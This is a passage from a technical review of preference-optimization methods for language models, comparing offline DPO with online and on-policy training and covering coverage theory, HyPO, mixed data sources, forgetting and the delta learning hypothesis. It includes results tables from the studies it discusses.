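Global coverage requires this for every possible policy. Local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

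Global coverage is a very strong requirement. A policy could put all its probability on a single response, so $C$ must be at least one divided by the reference probability of the least likely response. The toy problem of Tajwar and colleagues has $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ possible responses, so at least one must have a reference probability of $10^{-20}$ or less, and $C$ must be at least $10^{20}$.

DPO needs such wide coverage because its loss is computed only from the responses in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The dataset compares only A and B, which are equally good. The policy, which starts as the reference model, can shift to probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 without changing its DPO loss. The probabilities of A and B fall by the same factor, so the margin between them stays at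 zero and the loss stays at 0.693.

Song and colleagues show that a version of this failure can occur even if the policy's implied rewards for A and B are almost exactly right. The policy can still give C a little probability, and because the reference model never writes C, the KL divergence becomes infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite, but the loss is just as unaffected by what the policy does with a response whose probability under the reference model is $10^{-30}$.

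Online RL computes the KL penalty on responses that the policy writes itself. If the policy begins to write C, then C turns up in the samples and incurs a large penalty. Song and colleagues derive these bounds on how far each method can fall short of the best policy:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big) \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

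Here $J$ is the true average reward minus the KL penalty, and $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward over the reference model's responses. Both methods have the same $\varepsilon$, so the difference does not come from a better reward model. The online result assumes that the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, which keeps the policy's KL divergence below $2R'/\beta$. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL bound is 20.

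The local constant is at most as large as the global one, but it can still be very large, because a policy with a modest KL divergence from the reference model may make a few responses far more probable. The theorem therefore guarantees good online performance only if the local constant is small.

The result applies to DPO and IPO, but not to every method that uses fixed data. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several DPO-style policies on separate parts of a dataset and combine them cautiously, favouring responses on which they agree. When the method learns about each response separately, its guarantee requires the data to cover only a single policy. Some of the weakness that Song and colleagues identified therefore comes from the loss, and a more cautious offline method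 can avoid it.

Models that share features between responses can also learn from data that covers fewer responses. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, Song and colleagues trained on comparisons of 50 responses that excluded the best one. Both DPO and online RL still made the best response more likely. In another simulation, with 500 unrelated responses, DPO raised the average probability of responses outside the data without any evidence that they were good. A language model is somewhere between these cases, so counting the responses missing from a dataset exaggerates the danger of leaving them out.

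### HyPO, which samples without scoring

If much of the online advantage comes from applying the KL penalty to the policy's own output, then unlabelled samples should deliver part of it. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). At each update, the training program does the following:

1. It computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of offline pairs.
2. It samples responses from the current policy and estimates the KL divergence from the reference model on them.
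3. It updates the policy to lower the DPO loss plus $\lambda$ times that KL divergence, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the extra penalty.

No judge or reward model scores the new responses. The method takes more compute than DPO because the policy has to generate text, but it doesn't need the reward model and value model that PPO requires.

On summarisation, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, and kept the policy much closer to the reference model:

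| Policy | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

These are averages over three runs. The standard deviation was about 2.4 points for both methods at 1.4 billion parameters, so the gain there is less certain than at 2.8 billion.

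The team also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. HyPO scored 30.7 on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0, against 28.4 for DPO and 26.0 for the starting model. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

HyPO still performed worse than PPO on the summarisation task. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not fully explain the advantage of online training, and suggest that the separate reward model may generalise better. Even so, HyPO is the clearest evidence that fresh samples can help without any human or machine labels.

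### How one round improves the next

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the reference model, while Kim and colleagues track how it changes during on-policy DPO. If a round's batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to the best policy than the old one was. It therefore produces the best policy's typical responses more often, which makes the next batch more informative, as in the rare-response example.

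Their measure of coverage compares how much the responses' features vary under two policies. It is never larger than the greatest probability ratio and can be much smaller. Let $C$ be its worst value at the starting distance, $R$ a limit on the distance between the reference model and the best policy, and $\varepsilon$ the error that the team will accept in the policy's parameters. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of labelled pairs needed is

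$$n_{\mathrm{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad n_{\mathrm{on\text{-}policy}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The on-policy pairs are spread over about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the offline formula gives 1,000,000 pairs and the on-policy formula about 46,000. Both formulas omit constants that depend on the number of features and may be large, so these figures show how the requirements grow but can't be used to estimate the size of a real dataset.

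Offline and on-policy training both need roughly $C$ pairs before they learn anything reliable, because both begin by sampling from the reference model. After that, poor coverage increases the number of pairs offline training needs for every gain in precision, whereas it affects on-policy training mostly at the beginning. If coverage improves quickly enough, the best on-policy schedule uses large batches early, when coverage is poor, and a large final batch for precision.

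The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The policy is a linear softmax, which means that it adjusts the reference model's probabilities using a weighted sum of fixed features.
- Some setting of those weights gives the best policy exactly, and that policy's responses vary in every feature direction.
- Each batch is large enough to overcome the initial coverage, and coverage improves in a regular way as the policy approaches the best one.
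- An exact preference oracle labels the new pairs, so the labels follow the true preference probabilities in every round.

The last assumption matters most for the puzzle because an exact oracle gives new information about true preferences in each round, which a reward model fitted to old labels cannot do. With an imperfect judge, as Kim and colleagues note, the policy converges to the judge's preferences. The theorem therefore explains why fresh samples help a policy learn quickly from a judge, but not where a judge fitted only to the old labels gets its advantage.

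Their summarisation experiment has the same limit. A reward model of 6.9 billion parameters, much larger than the policy, labelled the new responses in every on-policy round. The on-policy run therefore had more information from the reward model than the offline run did. It performed better, as the theorem predicts, but the experiment did not compare the two methods with equal labels.

Kim and colleagues also show that careful sampling can reduce the number of rounds needed to two. Half of each batch comes from the policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to include the most informative responses. With this design, the number of pairs needed no longer depends on $C$. The design requires a calculation over the possible responses to each prompt, which would be difficult for free text, but it shows that well-chosen offline responses can partly replace on-policy ones.

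On-policy training does not always improve coverage. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure coverage by how many samples it takes, on average, to see a best response. In the rare-response example, the reference model takes 1,000 samples and the best policy about eight. They construct a problem in which the starting model takes at most six, yet REINFORCE makes the best response exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising. The algorithm shifts probability to responses that score above the current average but are not the best. Training then stalls because the policy hardly ever samples the best response.

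This failure occurs even when the rewards and updates are exact, and a KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent it. It is a worst case with a single prompt, and Huang and colleagues do not show how often it happens in real training. It also involves REINFORCE, which takes small steps towards a higher average reward and can pass through bad regions on the way, whereas Kim and colleagues assume that each round of DPO finds the exact minimum of its loss.

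### Judging can be easier to learn than writing

To explain why fresh samples can help even when the human labels are the same, Swamy and colleagues argue that a good reward model is often simpler than a good policy and so can be learned from fewer comparisons. Online training then searches for a policy that scores well under that reward model, which takes computation but no further labels.

In a maze, for example, a judge of routes only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and it can learn that rule from a few examples. A policy must learn which way to turn in every cell, so offline training could learn every turn directly only if the compared routes covered all the cells. Given the judge, a search program can find the turns by itself.

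The same reasoning explains why the equivalence theorem fails in practice. A reward model and a policy of the same size may be able to represent the same reward functions, but with limited data, training tends to find simple functions first. A simple reward function can correspond to a complicated policy. Offline DPO has to learn that policy directly, while online training searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward function.

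*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a case in which a response has $d$ features but its reward depends on only $k$ of them. With $n$ comparisons, the error of DPO is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward learner restricted to a few features can reach an error of order $k \ln d / n$. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the two rates are $10{,}000/n$ and about $92/n$, so the reward learner needs roughly a hundredth of the data if the constants are similar. Ordinary reward models have no such explicit restriction, so the argument applies to them only if training finds simple solutions without it.

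Experiments by Swamy and colleagues support parts of this account. Separate reward models ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO policies of the same size trained on the same data. They also chose better summaries from a set of samples. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose almost as well as ones of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

Two further experiments tested whether the online advantage would disappear when writing a summary was about as simple as judging one. In the first, the policy wrote summaries of only two words, and online DPO improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point of win rate. In the second, the gold reward was ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A judge can calculate this only if it has learned what each human summary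 contains, and a policy with that knowledge could write the summary itself. Online DPO gave no improvement here, although another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

The two-word test is weaker evidence than the ROUGE-L test, which kept summaries at their normal length. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better, and so the coverage theories also predict a smaller gap.

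On ordinary summaries, the online advantage stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as the team reduced the training data. The theory predicts that this advantage disappears when there are enough comparisons to determine the policy directly. The experiment did not use that many comparisons, so this prediction remains untested.

Online training may not beat DPO on the original labels when the reward model is weak. Shi and colleagues show that if the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward but the policy can represent the best policy, DPO does at least as well as two-stage training. If the policy is the limited part, two-stage training does at least as well as DPO, and in some cases online DPO does not close the gap.

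### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Tang and colleagues reject data coverage as the explanation, while Song and colleagues treat it as central, but their findings are compatible because they mean different things by coverage. Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment gave the offline policy all the responses from an online run, but not a KL penalty on the policy's own current output, which Song and colleagues say offline training lacks.

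The shuffling result is harder to reconcile with Kim and colleagues. In their setting, training finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss, which doesn't depend on the order of the pairs. Shuffled data from a whole online run would include the informative late batches, so a policy trained on it should do well, but it mostly did not. Some of the benefit of fresh samples must therefore come from the training process itself, in which each update corrects what the policy writes at that moment. A theory that considers only how informative the data is leaves this out.

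Swamy and colleagues doubt that the KL penalty explains much of the gap. Their online and offline runs used the same form of penalty but still performed differently, and some methods perform well without a reference model. HyPO's results fit this view, since controlling the KL divergence on fresh samples helped, but HyPO still did not match PPO. Neither group's experiments measure how much of the advantage comes from the penalty and how much from the judge. One way to test this would be to compare DPO, HyPO and online DPO on tasks where the judge is easy to learn and tasks where it is hard, keeping data coverage the same.

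Researchers also disagree about whether to keep replacing the reference model. Huang and colleagues recommend regularly replacing it with the latest policy, which in their theory prevents coverage from collapsing. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated replacement compounds the effect of the reward until the policy gives only its highest-scoring response. They saw a mild decline in REBEL, a method of this type, whose length-corrected AlpacaEval score peaked at 43.8 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. The advice differs because Huang and colleagues want the highest reward, while Kim and colleagues want to balance reward with closeness to the original reference model.

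All these ways of using fresh samples except HyPO depend on a judge that ranks the policy's new responses correctly. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model classified those responses much better than either type of policy did, but its accuracy fell as training moved the policy away from the original data.

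## Using responses from other models, alone or mixed with the model's own

Public preference datasets contain responses from many models, some much stronger than the one a team wants to train. A team that uses these responses doesn't need to sample from its own model, and the datasets may include answers that model would almost never write. Published results conflict on whether training on these responses works better than training on the model's own, largely because the comparisons start from models of very different quality.

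### Two rounds of training in every order

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, ran two rounds of DPO with every combination of on-policy and off-policy data. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, with responses from models ranging from GPT-4 to small open ones. For the on-policy pairs, the policy generated two responses to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a small judge, labelled both sets, so a difference between labellers could not explain the results.

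Of the three starting models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through SFT and RLHF, while Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B, had gone through SFT only. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, had only been pretrained, so the team first gave it one pass of SFT. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores.

| Training data | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
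| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained 9.45 points from its own responses and 3.14 from UltraFeedback. Zephyr gained 5.58 points from its own responses and 12.65 from UltraFeedback. Phi-2 lost 1.60 points with its own responses and gained 0.16 with UltraFeedback.

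The order of training mattered most for Zephyr. After a round on UltraFeedback, training on its own responses added 12.51 points, more than twice what it had added at the start. Training in the opposite order left Zephyr 11 points lower.

### The two proposed stages

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the policy rarely generates good responses and benefits from diverse pairs, which teach it what the judge rewards. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, the policy already generates fairly good responses and benefits more from high-quality data.

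Diversity here means how much the two responses in a pair differ, measured by their log-probabilities under the policy. Two responses from the same model tend to be more similar than responses from two different models.

To separate these properties from the data's source, the team trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr but had little internal diversity. They were also high quality. In a length-corrected comparison, a randomly chosen Llama-3 response beat UltraFeedback's preferred response 58.8% of the time.

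In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs improved Zephyr's score by 5.41 points, about the same as its own responses and less than half the gain from UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.55 points, compared with 3.00 for a second round on UltraFeedback and 12.51 for Zephyr's own responses. Responses from a stronger model were therefore not always better training data. The experiment can't show that diversity caused the difference, because it tested only one model and UltraFeedback also differs from the Llama-3 pairs in other ways.

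### How the boundary measure works

Sun and colleagues also propose a test for which stage a policy is in:

1. Take about 2,000 prompts that already have two off-policy responses, and sample two responses to each from the policy.
2. Have the judge compare each policy response with each off-policy response, which gives four comparisons per prompt.
3. Calculate the share of comparisons that the policy's responses win.

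Under the test, on-policy data is the better choice if the share is above 0.5, which puts the policy in the fine-tuning stage, and the off-policy dataset is better if the share is below 0.5. The paper prints the formula for the score in reverse, but its results make sense only if the score is the policy's share. The team estimates that the test takes 3.2% as much computation as one pass of DPO training.

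The justification starts from an ideal distribution $\pi_G$, defined by

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\pi_G$ is the rescaled exponential of the true reward, which Tajwar and colleagues also used to describe how far the reference model is from the best responses. The test estimates whether the policy's or the off-policy source's ranking of responses is closer to that of $\pi_G$.

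To make this calculable, Sun and colleagues assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other source's. Their measurements mostly support this assumption for the policy, but they could not check it for the mixed pool of models behind UltraFeedback. Under the assumption, the policy's ranking matches the judge's if and only if the judge prefers the policy's response, so in practice the test measures only which source's responses the judge prefers.

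This score also measures average quality, which can hide a useful contrast. Suppose the dataset has one excellent and one terrible response to a prompt, and both of the policy's responses fall between them. The policy wins two of the four comparisons and scores 0.5, even though the dataset's excellent response is better than both of the policy's.

With DPO, the test correctly identified the better data source in 14 of 15 cases, across five models at three points in training. Llama-3 scored between 0.62 and 0.69 and always did better with its own responses. Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B scored between 0.22 and 0.47 and always did better with UltraFeedback. Zephyr's score rose from 0.40 to 0.66 after its off-policy round, consistent with the change in which source helped it more.

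The test failed only for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Zephyr scored 0.58, but training on UltraFeedback then added 8.5 points, while training on its own responses added only 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of the time in a separate length-corrected comparison. That comparison used a different judge, so the result also shows how much the test depends on the choice of judge.

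### Are there really two stages?

The Zephyr results show that the best source of responses can change during training. The same kind of data became twice as useful after a round of training on UltraFeedback because Zephyr's own responses had improved, so sampling from it gave better training data.

The falling value of off-policy data is weaker evidence for a change of stage. UltraFeedback is a fixed dataset, so a second off-policy round repeats pairs the policy has already seen. Training on UltraFeedback added 12.65 points to Zephyr at the start, 8.52 after an on-policy round, and 3.00 after an off-policy round. For Llama-3, the corresponding gains were 3.14, 2.32 and 0.10. In both models, UltraFeedback lost most of its value only after the policy had already trained on it, so repetition could explain much of the fall.

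Zephyr was also the only one of the five models to cross the proposed boundary. Some of the other differences are too small to interpret. For example, after an on-policy round, Phi-2 gained 1.52 points from off-policy data and 1.34 from its own responses. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.7 points on the same benchmark when similar experiments were repeated with five random seeds.

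The data also do not show that 0.5 is the right boundary. A threshold of 0.6 would have classified all 15 DPO cases correctly, but this is easy to notice in hindsight, and no case scored between 0.47 and 0.58. A higher threshold would make sense if pairs from different models are useful partly because of their contrast, as they could then help even when their average quality is slightly lower.

The evidence therefore supports a gradual dependence on how good the policy's current responses are compared with the alternative, but it does not establish two distinct stages. Sun and colleagues themselves describe the transition as continuous and call the stages a simplified abstraction.

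Zhou and colleagues also found that the better source of responses depends on the model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better with its own responses, while an SFT version of Mistral-7B did slightly better with other models' responses. They too attribute the difference to the quality of the starting model's samples.

### When the other model is weaker

In CroCo, the multilingual study described earlier, Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on responses from aya-3B, a weaker model. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.7. When they used EuroLLM-9B's own responses instead, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 3.6.

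The 3.6-point gain was in Italian, and almost all of it came from one of three tests, where the score rose from 52.6 to 62.0. When the team trained on one language at a time, the average gain was about 0.7 points with the model's own responses and 0.1 with aya-3B's. Without Italian, both averages are about 0.2. The study is therefore weak evidence that on-policy data help because they are on-policy. It suggests that a weaker model's responses, used in the ordinary way, are unlikely to bring large gains, though pairs made only from weak models can work under other conditions.

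### Giving more weight to likely responses

Before these studies, Zhou and colleagues had tried to get some of the benefit of on-policy data without sampling. Their method, weighted preference optimization (WPO), multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight for each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}} = w(x,y_c)\, w(x,y_r)\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

The weight is higher if the current policy would be likely to write the response. So that long responses do not count for less, WPO averages over tokens:

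$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position. It corrects for the policy being more certain on some prompts than on others.

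For example, suppose that at every position the policy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The denominator is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. A response that always uses the second token has a weight of 0.3/0.46 = 0.65, and one that always uses the third has a weight of 0.1/0.46 = 0.22. A pair of these two responses has a weight of 0.65 × 0.22 = 0.14, compared with 1 in ordinary DPO.

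On UltraFeedback, WPO raised the Mistral model's AlpacaEval score to 24.4, compared with 20.6 for DPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WPO scored 33.8 and DPO scored 28.2. WPO still needed on-policy data, because changing the weights cannot add responses that the dataset lacks.

The team also tried weighting only one response in each pair. Weighting only the rejected response worked about as well as weighting both, while weighting only the chosen response usually did worse than ordinary DPO. This suggests that it matters more for the rejected response to be something the policy might write. Lowering the probability of a mistake the policy never makes has little direct effect on its output, but the policy can benefit from a good response it would not have written.

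### Mixing the two sources

Zhou and colleagues got their best results from mixed data. For each prompt, they sampled five responses from the starting model and added one from GPT-4 Turbo, which also scored all six. With ordinary DPO, Llama-3 scored 44.2 when trained on this data, compared with 28.2 when trained on UltraFeedback. The source of the responses may not explain the whole difference, because the two datasets also had different labellers. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the final benchmark, so using it to write and label training data may have inflated the result.

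Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, kept the judge, the loss and the number of pairs the same, and took half of the pairs from each source. They tested two starting models on two datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. These are the AlpacaEval scores:

| Starting model and dataset | Off-policy | On-policy | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
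| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

Mixing the model's own responses with those from other models gave the best results in all four cases, although neither source had a clear advantage alone. The mix also beat HyPO by 1.5 to 2.9 points. The paper reports an average gain of 6.03 points over the single sources, but based on its scores, this figure applies only to the Tülu model. The average gain for Llama-3.1 was about 3.0 points.

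An equal mix of on-policy and outside responses outperformed the other ratios that Li and Khashabi tried, but they tested this only on UltraFeedback. Greater variety alone doesn't explain the benefit of mixing. When they increased the variety of Llama-3.1's own responses with higher sampling temperatures or special prompts, quality fell and the scores were no better than with ordinary sampling. Results improved further when they kept only the 40% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest total reward and mixed them with an equal number of on-policy pairs. A team that mixes sources should therefore filter the outside responses for quality first.

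Li and Khashabi also found that the better method depended on the task. With Llama-3.1, on-policy training did better than off-policy training by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, but worse by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. This may be because open-ended questions have many good answers, and a pool of models covers more of them than one model does.

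This split is less certain than the benefit of mixing. Li and Khashabi divided AlpacaEval's 805 prompts into 16 categories, which average about 50 prompts each, so a three-point difference in a category of that size reflects only one or two prompts. The benchmark also measures which answer a judge prefers, not whether a mathematical answer is correct. In CroCo, on-policy DPO improved EuroLLM-9B's creative writing in nearly every language, and mathematics was its weakest category. Zhang and colleagues link the weak mathematics result to the small share of mathematics in their training prompts.

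Lambert, Morrison and colleagues also combine sources in *Tülu 3* (2024). For each prompt, they drew responses from several models in a pool of open and proprietary ones. They also included prompts with one response from their own SFT model and the other from the pool. GPT-4o rated the responses for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Adding on-policy responses gave better average results than using the pool alone. This recipe mixes sources within pairs, whereas SimpleMix combines pairs that each come from one kind of source.

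### Whether on-policy training forgets less

Training on new data can damage abilities that a model already has. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared on-policy reinforcement learning with SFT and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better at similar performance on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on the new task. Lambert reports an $R^2$ of 0.96 between forgetting and this divergence.

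Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training tends to find a solution close to the original model. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.30 and 0.01. The closest policy that is always correct keeps A about 30 times as likely as B, and has a KL divergence of $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$ from the original. SFT on examples that always give B would produce an equally accurate policy with a divergence of $-\ln 0.01 = 4.61$. On-policy training mostly strengthens A, because the model already generates it much more often.

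This comparison changes both the training method and the source of the responses, so it does not show whether on-policy DPO forgets less than off-policy DPO. CroCo gives some evidence on that question, because Zhang and colleagues also ran SFT on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The table shows the average changes alongside the earlier DPO averages, all from training on the seven languages together.

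| Method | EuroLLM-9B's own responses | aya-3B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.0 | −6.8 |
| DPO | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Using the weaker model's responses was very harmful with SFT, but the source of the responses made little difference with DPO. On-policy data did not always protect against forgetting. For example, aya-3B lost up to 10.5 points in a language after SFT on its own best responses.

DPO may have been safer partly because it changed the model less. Its learning rate was 40 times lower than SFT's, and the study does not compare the methods at equal KL divergence. Training with a preference loss can still damage a model. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-3's score on the GSM8K mathematics test fell from 75.8 to 66.7 after WPO on mixed data, but only to 74.7 after ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback.

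The evidence that on-policy reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT is therefore much stronger than the evidence that, within DPO, on-policy responses cause less forgetting than other models' responses. A team should test directly whether its model has kept its earlier abilities, whichever source of responses it uses.

### A rule for choosing a source

A reasonable rule is to run the boundary test on a few thousand prompts before training, and to choose according to the share of comparisons that the policy wins:

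- **Above about 0.6:** use the policy's own responses.
- **Below 0.5:** start with the other source, then repeat the test before the next round.
- **Between 0.5 and 0.6:** use an equal mix, after removing the weakest outside responses.

The 0.6 threshold comes from looking back at the results of Sun and colleagues, so it is only a rough guide. No study has tested the full rule. Support for mixing in the middle range is indirect. Li and Khashabi found that mixing worked when the two sources performed about equally well, but they did not measure boundary scores.

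A low score is less informative if the outside responses all come from one model, because Zephyr gained no more from Llama-3's pairs than from its own. Pairing responses from different models, or an outside response with one of the policy's own, may give a more useful contrast. For mathematics and code, a team can favour the policy's own responses when the score is close, especially if a program can check the answers.

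The starting model may also be too weak for either source to help much. Phi-2 gained only 0.6 points from its best two rounds, and Pythia-6.9B gained 1.0. More supervised fine-tuning is probably a better first step for such models.

A switch between data sources that works with one loss can hurt performance with another. When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, another pairwise loss, Llama-3 scored 28.9 after an off-policy round but fell to 12.7 after the on-policy round that followed. The boundary score of 0.66 had indicated that switch, so it is safer to keep the earlier checkpoint until the new one has been tested.

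## Building useful pairs from weak responses

Training a policy on a weaker model's responses usually brings small gains at best. But a weak response can be useful in a preference pair if the other response is even weaker. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even when it already writes better responses than both.

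The quality delta of a pair is the quality of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The delta learning hypothesis is that, for some pairs with a positive delta, preference training makes the policy better than the chosen response, even though that response is no better than what the policy already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on such a response therefore hurts or at best does nothing. Not every pair with a positive delta produces this gain from preference training.

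Geng and colleagues first saw the effect in a filtered version of UltraFeedback. They removed every response from models rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The strongest remaining model, Vicuna-33B, had a lower rating than either of the two Llama models they planned to train. SFT on the chosen response in each pair lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, SFT lowered the score from 57.8 to 54.0 and DPO raised it to 59.0.

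### Three bold sections preferred to two

Geng and colleagues tested the idea by defining quality as the number of bold section headings in a response, which they could measure exactly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote responses with a set number of headings, and a program checked the count. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

| Training | Average number of bold sections |
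|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate three-section responses lowered its section count towards three. Training it with DPO to prefer three sections to two raised the count to 81, although no training response had more than three. Reversing the pairs reduced the count, and pairs with equal numbers of sections barely changed it (last two rows), which rules out a general side effect of DPO.

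The figure of 81.1 also shows the risk of overshooting. In one example that Geng and colleagues print, the trained model put almost every word in bold, raising the count from 5 to 89. The model could learn from the pairs that three sections were better than two, but not where to stop. More sections always counted as better in this experiment, so the result was a success by definition. Most real qualities have a best level, and a policy that learns "more detail" or "more caution" from such pairs can go well past it. Not all of the overshoot comes from the pairs, however, because SFT on nine-section responses also produced far more than nine sections.

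A second experiment used pairs that differed in general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses to 50,000 prompts, and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the rejected ones. The team then trained the 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs, so the chosen responses were no better than what it could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on its own responses lowered it to 62.7. These changes are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but they are small.

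### An 8-billion-parameter model trained on weak pairs

The main test started from the Tülu 3 recipe, whose pool included models as large as 72 billion parameters and whose GPT-4o ratings cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept only the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. One small model wrote every chosen response and the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected one, with no judge comparing them. With a 3-billion-parameter model writing the chosen responses, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

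The table shows scores on four individual benchmarks and the average over all 11. MATH, like GSM8K, tests mathematics, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Model | Average | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.8 | 66.2 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55.5 | 75.7 | 39.6 | 76.5 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 57.5 | 77.7 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 17.8 |
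| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, before DPO | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| After Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 72.5 | 15.8 |
| After Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 75.0 | 24.9 |
| After Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| After the Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 80.4 | 32.8 |

The best weak pairs matched the Tülu 3 data. Their 0.4-point lead is too small to show that they were better, especially since the team chose the best of five random seeds for its top setting.

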